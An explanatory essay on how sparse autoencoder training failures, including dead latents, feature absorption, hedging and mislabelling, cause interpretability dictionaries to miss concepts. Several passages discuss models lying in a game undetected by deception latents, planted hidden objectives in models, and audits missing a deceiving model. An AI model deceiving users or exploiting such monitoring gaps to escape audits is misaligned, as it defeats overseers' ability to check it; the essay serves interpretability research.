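# How Training Failures in Sparse Autoencoders Affect Which Concepts Interpretability Can Find

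## What a feature dictionary is and how a concept can be missing from it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It breaks that activity into a long list of units called latents. Each latent switches on for only a small share of inputs, and a person can often say in a few words what those inputs have in common, such as Arabic text, bugs in code or the Golden Gate Bridge. The latents of a trained SAE make up a dictionary, which researchers use as an inventory of the concepts inside the model. Some of the concepts they look for matter for safety, such as deception, power-seeking or the refusal of harmful requests.

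### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the token as a vector, often a few thousand numbers long, called its activation. A single number in this vector typically responds to several unrelated properties of the text. Numbers that track only one property, such as whether the text is French or sarcastic, seem to be rare in language models.

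*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set out the explanation on which most SAE work rests. It proposes that a model represents a property as a direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is a sum of such directions, each scaled by how strongly the property is present. A direction that the model itself uses in this way is a feature. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. A model can therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Because these features are not exactly at right angles, they interfere, and one active feature makes others look slightly active. This interference stays low if each feature is absent from most inputs, because features are then seldom active at the same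 time.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They thought it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

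### What an SAE computes

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a very large stock, one can try to recover the stock. An SAE takes an activation x and produces a copy of it, x̂, in three steps. The encoder gives every latent a score, by multiplying the activation with weights that belong to that latent and adding a constant:

score of latent i = wᵢ · x + bᵢ

A sparsity rule then turns the scores into firing strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero. Finally the decoder adds up the directions of the latents that fired, each scaled by its strength, plus a constant vector c:

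x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c

A latent has encoder weights, which determine when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it fires. Training can leave the two mismatched.

A dictionary has far more latents than the activations it describes have dimensions. The largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, had 34 million latents. Its L0, the average number of latents active per token, was below 300.

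The sparsity rule has three main versions. Suppose four latents score 5, 2, 0.3 and −1. The original version keeps every positive score (a function called ReLU), so the first three latents fire. It also adds an L1 penalty to the training objective, equal to the sum of the firing strengths (here 7.3) times a coefficient λ. This penalty discourages unnecessary firing, but it also reduces the strength of latents that should fire.

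Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1 only the 5 survives. Latents now compete, and one that matches the input quite well stays silent if k others score higher. (A variant, BatchTopK, applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so that some may use more latents than others.)

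*Jumping Ahead* (2024) proposed the third version, JumpReLU, for SAEs. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and penalises the number of active latents instead of their strengths. Thresholds of 1 would leave the 5 and the 2 unchanged and set the 0.3 to zero. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU, and much of the research on SAE failures uses these dictionaries.

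Training adjusts the weights to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible over hundreds of millions or even billions of tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sparsity penalty)

The first term of the training loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is a sparsity penalty, either the L1 sum of the latents or the count of active latents. TopK omits this penalty because its activation rule enforces sparsity directly. Some training recipes add another term to keep latents from becoming permanently inactive.

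Nothing in this formula refers to concepts. It uses no human labels, and the loss is the same whether or not a person could name what a latent responds to. Researchers hope that sparse reconstruction will also produce nameable latents. It does produce many, but Templeton and colleagues call the loss "only a proxy" for what they want, and Gao and colleagues describe how far the two can diverge. A dictionary of unlimited width that fired a single latent per input could copy every activation perfectly by having a latent for every point in the space, which would give it an excellent loss without explaining anything.

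A less extreme gap arises because squared error weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, which may have little to do with how much the direction affects behaviour. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Braun and colleagues (2024) in which an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for a cluster around one high-variance direction. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output and its later activations used two. When Braun and colleagues overwrote that direction with values from other inputs at every token after the first, the model's output barely changed. By the same logic, giving a latent to a concept that shifts activations slightly may do little to reduce the ordinary loss, even if the concept shifts behaviour a lot.

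### What training does to latents

Researchers have described four ways in which a trained dictionary departs from one latent per concept.

A dead latent never fires over a long stretch of data, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 million tokens. It counts toward the dictionary's size but represents no concept.

Feature splitting replaces one latent of a small dictionary with several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

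In feature absorption, a general latent does not fire on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific latent carries its direction in those cases. The term comes from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024). *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that fires on all of them except "Lily", because another latent specifically represents "Lily".

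*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) identifies feature hedging, which happens when a dictionary has too few latents and mixes correlated concepts into one latent. For example, if texts about dogs often mention leashes and only one latent is available for both concepts, the "dog" latent will also include a small part of the "leash" concept.

Widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Chanin and colleagues expect hedging to be the norm in language models, since even very wide dictionaries appear to miss features and almost every feature correlates with another.

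### Four ways a search can fail

One way to look for a concept in a dictionary is to feed the model texts that contain it and see which latents fire. Templeton and colleagues mostly did this. The strongest latents on a single prompt often had to do with syntax or punctuation. They got better results with sets of prompts, including "negative" prompts without the concept, to filter out latents that fired on everything. The other way is to read short descriptions of the latents and pick the promising ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two methods can disagree. In its illustration, three latents fire on tigers, but one also fires on cars, so a search that starts from "tiger" finds a latent whose accurate description is "tiger or car".

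Either kind of search can fail because no latent represents the concept, because the latent for it misses some cases, because the concept is spread over many latents, or because a good latent has the wrong label. Only the wrong label arises after training. The other three problems are properties of the dictionary itself, so better labelling cannot fix them.

A dictionary may have no latent for a concept because it was too small or because too many of its latents died. Hedging can also merge a concept into the latent for a more common, related one. The list of latents doesn't show that a concept is missing. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains, and they had no estimate of the total.

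A latent that misses cases is harder to notice because researchers usually check a latent by reading the texts on which it fires most strongly. This tests precision, the share of its firings that are correct, but not recall, the share of true cases on which it fires. Absorption lowers recall without affecting precision. For example, a dictionary might have a latent for dishonesty and a more specific one for financial fraud. If the fraud latent absorbed the dishonesty latent on fraud cases, the dishonesty latent would still fire on many convincing examples of dishonesty, but it would not fire on fraud.

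Spreading a concept over several latents is often harmless. In their work on absorption, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L", and these two are easy to recombine. But Shi and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, in which a binary fact about a name's position in the sentence was spread over at least ten latents. Each fired on its own small set of prompts, and the sets made no sense to a reader. Some representations may also not suit single directions. The days of the week, for example, lie on a circle in two dimensions, so a dictionary can only represent them with several latents that each cover part of the circle.

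Wrong labels come from the way researchers name latents in bulk. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Position*. A language model receives texts on which the latent fires strongly and texts on which it fires weakly, and proposes what the first group has in common. To score the proposal, a language model then marks which texts contain the concept, and its marks are compared with the latent's actual firing. Both steps can go wrong. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scored highly on an earlier scoring method, though it was much too broad. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on the language model BERT, in which annotators found a pattern in 82% of the top-example sets for random directions, compared with 80% for real coordinates of the model and 14% for random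 sets of sentences. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence, and Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, treat automatic names as hypotheses that need support from held-out examples and interventions.

A label like "deception" is especially likely to mislead. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying. A latent that fires on stories about con men could fairly be labeled "deception" and still have no connection to the model's own behavior.

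### Missing from the dictionary or missing from the model

Finding no latent for a concept does not prove that the model lacks the concept, because no dictionary is complete. Every activation equals the SAE's reconstruction plus an error. Whatever the latents fail to reconstruct stays in that error, where the model can still use it.

Wu and Che built a shared dictionary from several open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, applied it to a model not used to build it, and trained a second SAE only on what the shared dictionary failed to reconstruct. They tested this method by planting odd objectives in two such models, including promoting a fictional dessert brand. The second SAE's top-ranked latent corresponded to the planted objective in all six runs. For comparison, they trained an ordinary SAE from scratch on one of the two models, Mistral, and its top-ranked latent did not correspond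 to the planted objective. The result shows that a model can act on something that is missing from one dictionary but found by another. It is little evidence of how often natural concepts end up in the reconstruction error, because the planted objectives were narrow behaviours that the researchers inserted themselves.

Researchers can also wrongly blame the dictionary for something that is true of the model. Shi and colleagues point out that a model may itself merge two correlated features, in which case a latent that mixes them describes the model correctly, even if it looks untidy. Sometimes the model lacks the concept altogether. Researchers can check for this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a concept chosen in advance. If the probe detects a concept that the dictionary is missing, the activations contain information about it. But Shi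 and colleagues note that probes can read many properties from randomly initialised networks, so only an intervention on the activations can establish that the model uses that information.

These failures matter because people use feature dictionaries to assess models. Anthropic lists SAE features among the practical tools in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Templeton and colleagues hoped that such features might one day reliably reveal whether a model is lying. An auditor who searches a dictionary and finds no active deception latent may conclude that there is no deception, but any of the four failures could produce the same result in a model that is deceiving its user. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports a similar result, in which latents with automatic labels for deception seldom fired while models lied in a game.

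Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful when the researcher does not know beforehand which concept to look for, and that simpler methods do better when the concept is known. That seems right, but it means SAEs are most useful where omissions are hardest to catch. An auditor can measure what the dictionary missed about a known concept by collecting labelled examples and training a probe, but has nothing to compare the dictionary against when the concept is unknown.

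Whether safety-relevant concepts fare worse than others is a separate question. A concept that is rare in the training text may lack a latent for that reason alone, and a general concept with many specific subtypes is open to absorption whatever its subject. Deception is plausibly both rare and general. Templeton and colleagues raised the possibility that concepts of dishonesty might get grouped into latents in misleading ways, though they had seen no evidence of it. A missing deception latent would not show that safety-relevant concepts fare worse, because a harmless concept that is equally rare and general might be missing too. Testing this requires comparing safety-relevant concepts with others of equal rarity and generality. If the safety-relevant ones go missing more often, auditors face a specific bias against the concepts they most want to find. If not, failure rates measured on harmless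 concepts would be a reasonable guide to the dangerous ones.

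## Dead latents and why part of a dictionary never activates

Dead latents are the easiest training failure to count, and the early large dictionaries had many of them. Of the 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, only 12 million were alive. Gao and colleagues, who cite that figure, saw up to 90% of latents die in their own GPT-2 small runs without countermeasures. With countermeasures, they reduced the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4.

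A dead latent rarely recovers by itself. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that weight. A latent that never fires adds nothing to the reconstruction, so a small change in its weights doesn't change the loss, and the gradient is zero. The latent stays dead unless something else in the SAE changes enough to make it fire.

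### Countermeasures

The first widely used remedy was resampling. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied it to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*. At four points during training, they identified the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. They then measured the loss on 819,200 random inputs and drew one input for each dead latent, favouring those that the SAE reconstructed worst. They set the latent's decoder direction to that input, scaled to length one, and its encoder weights to a short vector in the same direction, so that the latent would fire only weakly at first and cause little disruption. Resampling worked better than leaving dead latents alone, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge.

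Gao and colleagues instead trained with an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It uses the dead latents with the highest scores, typically 512 of them, to build a reconstruction ê of the SAE's error, e = x − x̂. It then adds ‖e − ê‖², multiplied by a small coefficient (typically 1/32), to the training loss. This gives those dead latents a gradient that pushes them towards reconstructing what the live latents miss. AuxK adds about 10% to the computation.

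Gao and colleagues combined AuxK with transposed initialisation, in which each latent's encoder weights start out parallel to its decoder direction, so a new latent responds to activations that resemble what it would add to the reconstruction. They attribute most of the fall in dead latents to these two measures together.

Anthropic's researchers kept the share of dead latents low by other means. In an April 2024 update in their Transformer Circuits Thread, they reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, so they used neither resampling nor "ghost grads", an earlier relative of AuxK. In *Circuits Updates*, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) describe a later recipe that raises the scores of latents that do not fire by adding a small penalty on them. They also set each latent's encoder constant before training so that all latents fire equally often at the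 start. They found the penalty "extremely helpful" but did not test every part of the recipe separately.

### Latents that are dead before training

None of this explains why some models produce many more dead latents than others. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained SAEs with identical settings and got almost no dead latents on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure. Subject matter can't be the whole reason, because within a single protein model, ESM3, the rate ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. In the badly affected layers, most latents were dead before the first training step, although the researchers had expected a slow breakdown during training.

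In those layers, a few components of the activation are large and almost the same on every input. Suppose one of them is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with an encoder weight of +0.01 on that component gets 10 added to its score on every input and always fires, while a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets 10 subtracted and never fires. Only latents whose weight on that component is very near zero respond to what the input contains.

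The same reasoning works for any set of activations. Let μ be the average activation. At the start of training the constants are zero, so a latent's score splits into two parts:

score of latent i = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

The first part, the shift, is the same for every input, while the second, the signal, varies. Whether a latent can ever fire depends on how its shift compares with its largest signal.

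Each latent's encoder weights start as a random vector of length one. In a space of d dimensions, multiplying such a vector with a fixed vector v gives a number that is approximately normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖v‖/√d. Across latents, the shifts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d. Across inputs, a latent's signal has a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d, where σ lists the standard deviations of the activation's individual dimensions. The ratio of the two is what Simon and colleagues call outlier severity:

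γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

A latent is dead by ReLU if its score stays below zero on all N inputs in the test. The largest of N signals will be about C standard deviations above zero, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For the 100,000 inputs that Simon and colleagues used, C is 4.26. If a latent's shift lies further below zero than that, one expects fewer than one input to rescue it. The share of latents with such a shift is

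P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The number of dimensions cancels out, so the formula applies to both small and large models. The choice of N also matters little, since C rises only to 4.75 with a million inputs.

TopK sets a higher bar, because a latent must also be among the k highest scores out of n at least once. When γ is large, the shifts differ so much between latents that roughly the same k latents win on every input. The bar then sits at the shift that only k of the n latents exceed, which is t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) standard deviations above the average shift. Putting this bar in place of zero gives

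P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

This share includes the latents that are already dead by ReLU.

In a dictionary of 8,192 latents with k = 64, t_k is 2.42. At γ = 5, C/γ is 0.85, so the first formula gives Φ(−0.85), or about 20% of latents dead by ReLU, and the second gives Φ(1.57), or about 94% dead by TopK. At γ = 15, C/γ is 0.28, and the shares rise to about 39% and 98%. The ReLU share levels off at 50%, because half of all random directions have a positive component along the mean. The TopK share levels off at 1 − k/n, here 99.2%, when TopK selects the same 64 latents for every input.

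Simon and colleagues compared these predictions with real activations from 454 combinations of model and layer, taken from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. With no fitted parameters, the rank correlation between γ and the initial death rate was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. The 454 results are not fully independent, because layers of the same model resemble each other, but the relation held within model families as well as between them. When the ReLU formula was wrong, it mostly predicted too many deaths. Some ESM3 layers, for example, occasionally produce signals of eight standard deviations, which activate latents that would stay dead if the signals were normally distributed.

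### Why training revives some latents and not others

Many SAEs subtract a learned bias vector (the decoder's constant c) from the activation before computing any scores, and add it back at the end. If this bias equaled μ, every shift would disappear. Training does fix the problem this way, but slowly.

In Simon and colleagues' experiments on synthetic activations with γ = 20, latents that had died because TopK excluded them revived within about 200,000 steps. The latents selected early in training fire strongly because they are reconstructing the mean. Once they have learned it, their scores fall and other latents enter the top k. Revival was just as fast when the researchers froze the bias. Latents that were dead because of ReLU, however, revived only as the bias approached μ, and none revived when the bias was frozen.

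The bias learns slowly for two reasons. The effect of changing an encoder weight is proportional to the size of the input, while the effect of changing the bias is not, so the latents learn a large mean long before the bias can. After that, little error is left to correct the bias. At γ of 5 or less, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. At γ of 30 or more, it had reached only 50–70% after 2 million steps, and 75–90% of the latents were still dead. Real models can be worse, because the absolute size of μ also matters. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and started with about 98% of latents dead, but the mean of AlphaFold3's activations is 160 times as large. After the same amount of training, the share of dead latents had fallen to 83% for ESM3 but was still 98% for AlphaFold3.

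AuxK does not make the bias change faster. It also passes the scores of dead latents through ReLU, so a latent with a negative score contributes nothing to the auxiliary reconstruction and still gets no gradient. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which trains SAEs on a vision-language model, reports the same problem and addresses it with a "leaky" ReLU that gives negative scores a small gradient.

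AuxK protects latents on the other route, where some latents drop below zero as the early winners' scores fall and become dead by ReLU. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death. AuxK gives latents that are losing the TopK competition a gradient that holds them above zero. This nearly eliminated collateral death up to γ = 20. At γ = 30 it no longer helped, and most of the latents that were dead by ReLU had been dead from the start.

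### Mean-centring

If the shift is the cause, removing it should prevent the deaths. Simon and colleagues removed it by setting the bias to the centre of the activations before training, which is known as mean-centring. Without an auxiliary loss, this cut the share of latents dead at the start of training from 83% to almost none on ESM3, and from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3. By the end of training on a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead in the ordinary SAE and about 25% in the one with AuxK, while the share in the centred SAE had stayed near zero.

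For the same layer, they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent that detected them with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) above 0.7.

| Latents in the dictionary | Concepts found, ordinary start | Concepts found, centred start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred dictionary found more concepts than an ordinary one four times its size, which is the most direct evidence that dead latents make a dictionary miss concepts. But they were clearly not the only reason, because even the best dictionary missed 60 of the 187 concepts. The list was also favourable, since Simon and colleagues had picked it from 833 concepts by keeping those that were already at least moderately detectable in a related protein model.

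Centring activations on their mean can fail when a few tokens have extreme activations, because these pull the mean away from where most activations lie. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, centring on the mean raised the share of latents dead at the start of training from 55% to 89%. Centring on the geometric median, which extreme values affect much less, reduced it to zero. For the genomic model Evo1, centring still left 73% of latents dead at the start. Nearly all the variation in Evo1's activations lies along 4 of 4,096 directions, so latents that don't line up with those 4 are never among the k most active latents that TopK keeps. Rescaling the activations to vary equally in every direction removed these deaths too, but it also changes how much each part of the activation counts in the SAE's reconstruction loss.

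### Which concepts lose their latents

In the formulas, whether a latent dies depends on whether its random starting direction points towards or away from the mean, not on what it represents. Before training, no latent is tied to a particular concept, whether deception or commas. A dictionary of 32,000 latents with 70% dead has only 9,600 available to represent concepts. Safety-relevant concepts are more likely to be missed if small dictionaries generally represent them poorly, for example because they are rare.

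Dead latents could also make some concepts harder to find than others. The surviving latents all start on one side of the mean, so fewer of them start near a concept whose direction points the other way. This may not matter, because living latents can change direction during training. Simon and colleagues report how many concepts centring recovered but not which ones, so their results don't show whether this bias exists. Even if it does, there is no obvious reason it would affect safety-relevant concepts in particular.

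### How much of this applies to language models

Simon and colleagues trained dictionaries without dead latents on every language model they tried (GPT-2, Pythia-410M and ModernBERT-Large). Some layers started with many dead latents, including 33% in one layer of GPT-2 and 51% in one of ModernBERT-Large, which is about as many as in the less affected protein models. Centring removed them all, so a large offset in the activations probably isn't what keeps concepts out of dictionaries for language models.

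These were small models, however, and small dictionaries of 8,192 latents. Other groups have found plenty of dead latents in language models:

- Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, report about 20% in ordinary ReLU dictionaries of about 4,000 latents for Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B.
- Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, found 61–83% in three layers of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, and 54–69% in Gemma 2 2B. They had switched the auxiliary loss off for this test and trained on only 50 million tokens.
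- The 90% that Gao and colleagues saw came from a dictionary of 2 million latents.

The offset is unlikely to explain the last two cases, because both groups normally set the bias to the geometric median before training, so their SAEs were already centred. Gao and colleagues also describe latents that stop firing during training, which is a different problem from never having fired.

Latents may die during training for several reasons. Simon and colleagues show that too strong a sparsity penalty can kill about 80% of latents in a centred SAE that started with none dead, and that too high a learning rate can also kill latents. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute dead latents to the L1 penalty. When many directions in a dictionary are similar, a slight change in the input can change which latents ought to fire,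 and they argue that a one-layer encoder cannot learn a rule that changes so abruptly. On synthetic data with very similar directions, TopK lost over 95% of its latents at typical settings, and their own method still lost about 41%. They made the directions similar by adding a shared component to each one. If the firing strengths are mostly positive, as they are in an SAE, that component also gives the data a large mean, so the experiment may partly reproduce the offset problem.

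Brzozowski and Chung instead attribute dead latents to encoders drifting away from their decoders. They force the product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction to equal one, which nearly eliminates dead latents without an auxiliary loss. Naihin and Stambler change the score so that it depends mainly on the activation's direction and much less on its length. Without the auxiliary loss, this cut the share of dead latents to 0.1% or less in Gemma 2 2B, but only from 83% to 72% in one layer of Qwen3-8B.

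Since such different changes all work to some degree, the success of any one of them is weak evidence about the cause. Simon and colleagues have a stronger case for their mechanism, because they predicted death rates in advance and showed that freezing the bias blocks recovery. I would not treat any of these explanations as established for death during training in large language-model dictionaries. This uncertainty may not matter much in practice, since Naihin and Stambler kept at least 99% of latents alive with the auxiliary loss on.

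### Whether living latents are useful

A latent can fire without representing anything a person could name. Bricken and colleagues found a large group of latents that fired about once in 10 million tokens. Almost none of these were interpretable, while almost all of the more active ones were. Neel Nanda, who replicated their work on another one-layer model, found no dead latents, but more than half belonged to a similar group of rarely firing latents, and nearly all of those had the same encoder direction. A February 2024 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread attributes the shared direction to the bias, which lets the encoder lower a latent's score indirectly. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also finds that some latents counted as dead do fire, but very rarely, so the number counted as dead can depend on how many tokens are checked.

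The best evidence that revived latents can be useful also comes from Bricken and colleagues, who found that resampling increased the number of latents in the more active, mostly interpretable group. They did not report how many of the resampled latents ended up there, and results on ESM3 give reason not to assume that most did. When Simon and colleagues rescaled all activations to the same length, the share of dead latents fell from about 75% to about 20%, but the dictionary captured fewer biological concepts than the one trained without rescaling.

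Naihin and Stambler give a similar example in a language model. They trained two dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Qwen3-8B that differed only in how they computed scores. Both used the auxiliary loss and had almost no dead latents. On eight labelled classification tasks, the best single latents averaged 66.7% accuracy in the ordinary dictionary and 81.3% in the one that scored mainly by direction. Only 13.4% of the ordinary dictionary's live latents had a close match in the other dictionary. When the rest fired, 86% of the time it was on the quarter of tokens with the longest activations. Naihin and Stambler conclude that these latents mostly track the activation's length, which the model largely discards before its next computation.

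That conclusion may be too strong. A latent with no match in another dictionary can still be meaningful, and a language model judged about 20% of latents interpretable in both dictionaries. The unmatched latents may represent things the eight tasks do not cover. The difference in accuracy is harder to dismiss, and dead latents cannot explain it.

A revived latent could get a high interpretability score without having learned a direction that the model uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs in which either the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting weights. At most 1% of their latents were dead, and automatic scoring rated the latents nearly as interpretable as those of fully trained SAEs. Even with a frozen encoder, where random weights determine what each latent responds to, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

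## How the pressure for sparsity hides general concepts inside specific ones

Even a live, well-labelled latent can miss many of the cases its label covers because of feature absorption. Training for sparsity directly causes this, because the loss is lower when a general latent stays inactive wherever a more specific latent can supply the general latent's direction. Chanin and colleagues showed why with an example small enough to work through by hand.

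### Why absorption lowers the loss

Suppose a model has two perpendicular features, each of length one. The parent, say "starts with S", is present in 25% of inputs. The child, say the word "short", is present in 5% of inputs, always together with the parent. The SAE has two latents, so it has room for both features.

In the faithful solution, each latent fires whenever its feature is present, so both fire on "short". In the absorbed solution, the parent latent is silent on "short", and the child latent points halfway between the two features and adds both at once. Both solutions reconstruct every input exactly. Only the firing strengths differ:

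| Input | Share of inputs | Faithful: parent latent, child latent | Absorbed: parent latent, child latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parent alone | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Expected L1 penalty | | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The child latent has to fire at 1.41 (the square root of 2) because its direction has length one, while the sum of the two features is longer. One latent at 1.41 still adds less to the sparsity penalty than two latents at 1. Since neither solution has any reconstruction error, the absorbed solution has the lower loss however small the coefficient λ is. The parent latent now fires on 20 of every 25 inputs that contain its feature, so its recall is 80%, while its precision is still 100%.

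Chanin and colleagues also prove that nothing stops training from moving gradually from one solution to the other. Call the features f₁ (parent) and f₂ (child), and let δ run from 0 (faithful) to 1 (fully absorbed):

encoder of the parent latent = f₁ − δf₂

decoder of the child latent = f₂ + δf₁

On an input with both features, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent supplies the missing δf₁, so the reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂. The proof lets decoder directions grow longer than one, which makes the expected penalty 0.20 + 0.05 × (2 − δ). This falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ rises from 0 to 1. Many SAEs fix the length at one, since training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making every direction longer and every firing weaker. With that constraint, the penalty is 0.20 + 0.05 × (1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)), which still falls over the whole range, from 0.30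 to about 0.27. An SAE that started at the faithful solution would therefore drift away from it in either case.

TopK has no L1 penalty, but it leads to the same result. The absorbed solution uses one of the k available places for "short" instead of two, and the SAE can use the free place to reconstruct something else. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes one of several training objectives meant to reduce absorption, proves that both L1 and TopK favour the absorbed solution. Chanin and colleagues saw absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 synthetic features.

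### Why independent concepts survive

The argument depends on the child never appearing without the parent. If the two features occurred independently, the parent would be absent from 75% of the inputs that contain the child. A child latent that had absorbed the parent's direction would add it to all of those inputs, and the parent latent could not subtract it, because firing strengths are never negative. The reconstruction error would far outweigh the small gain in sparsity.

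Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training SAEs with four latents on four synthetic features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE showed absorption for those two but still recovered the other two.

Absorption can occur even when the child feature sometimes appears without the parent. In another run, this happened 5% of the time, and the parent latent fired at 0.67 on inputs with both features, compared with 1.00 when the parent appeared alone. Chanin and colleagues call this partial absorption. It also occurred when the parent feature's strength varied between inputs. With the child present, the parent latent fired at 0.22 when the parent feature was at full strength and did not fire when that strength dropped to 0.75.

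### First letters in a real model

Testing for absorption in a real dictionary requires a general concept with a known answer for every input, many specific cases of it, and a visible effect on what the model writes. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B, which is good at this task, a prompt that lists some words with their first letters, such as "tartan" with T and "mirth" with M, and ends with a new word whose first letter the model has to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, using 80% of the words and keeping the rest for testing. For each letter, they then took the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe.

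Most letters had one or two obvious candidate latents, but no dictionary detected the letters as well as the probes did. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in dictionaries with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in those with a high L0.

In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, one candidate looks like a clean latent for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on most such words but doesn't fire on "short", although both the probe and the model get the letter right. A latent for variants of the word "short" fires instead. This latent's decoder direction is only slightly aligned with the S probe (a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's), but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds about as much of the S direction as the S latent normally would.

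Alignment alone does not show that the model uses this component, so Chanin and colleagues ran an ablation. They zeroed one latent at a time, kept the SAE's reconstruction error in place so that nothing else changed, and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score of the other letters. Removing the "short" latent lowered this relative score by more than 6 points, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they repeated the test after removing only the S component from the "short" latent's direction, the effect disappeared, which showed that the information that "short" starts with S was passing through a latent anyone would label "short".

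This matters for interventions as well as detection. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that the model outputs by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another letter. In layers 7 to 9 this worked fairly well on average, but it succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since switching off the "starts with S" latent does nothing to a word where it was already inactive.

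### Telling absorption from harmless splitting

Some missed cases are not a problem, because a split like the one between lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" is easy to undo. Chanin and colleagues therefore looked for such splits before counting absorption. They trained a classifier on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. If adding a latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split. For L, the second latent raised the score by about 0.08 and later ones by less than 0.01 each. For N, no additional latent raised it by as much as 0.01. The 0.03 threshold has become a convention, and *Tree SAE* still used it in 2026.

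Absorption leaves gaps that a few extra latents cannot fill. Finding every word that starts with S would take the main latent, the latent for "short", and every other word-specific latent that has absorbed the letter. The labels of those word-specific latents don't show that they are needed.

Splitting can also come from the shape of a representation, as with the circle of weekdays. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives a lower bound on the number of latents such features need. If a feature needs d dimensions but only k latents may fire for it, with k smaller than d, the number required grows at least in proportion to (1/ε)^((d − k)/k), where ε is the largest error allowed. For a two-dimensional feature with one active latent, halving the allowed error doubles this bound.

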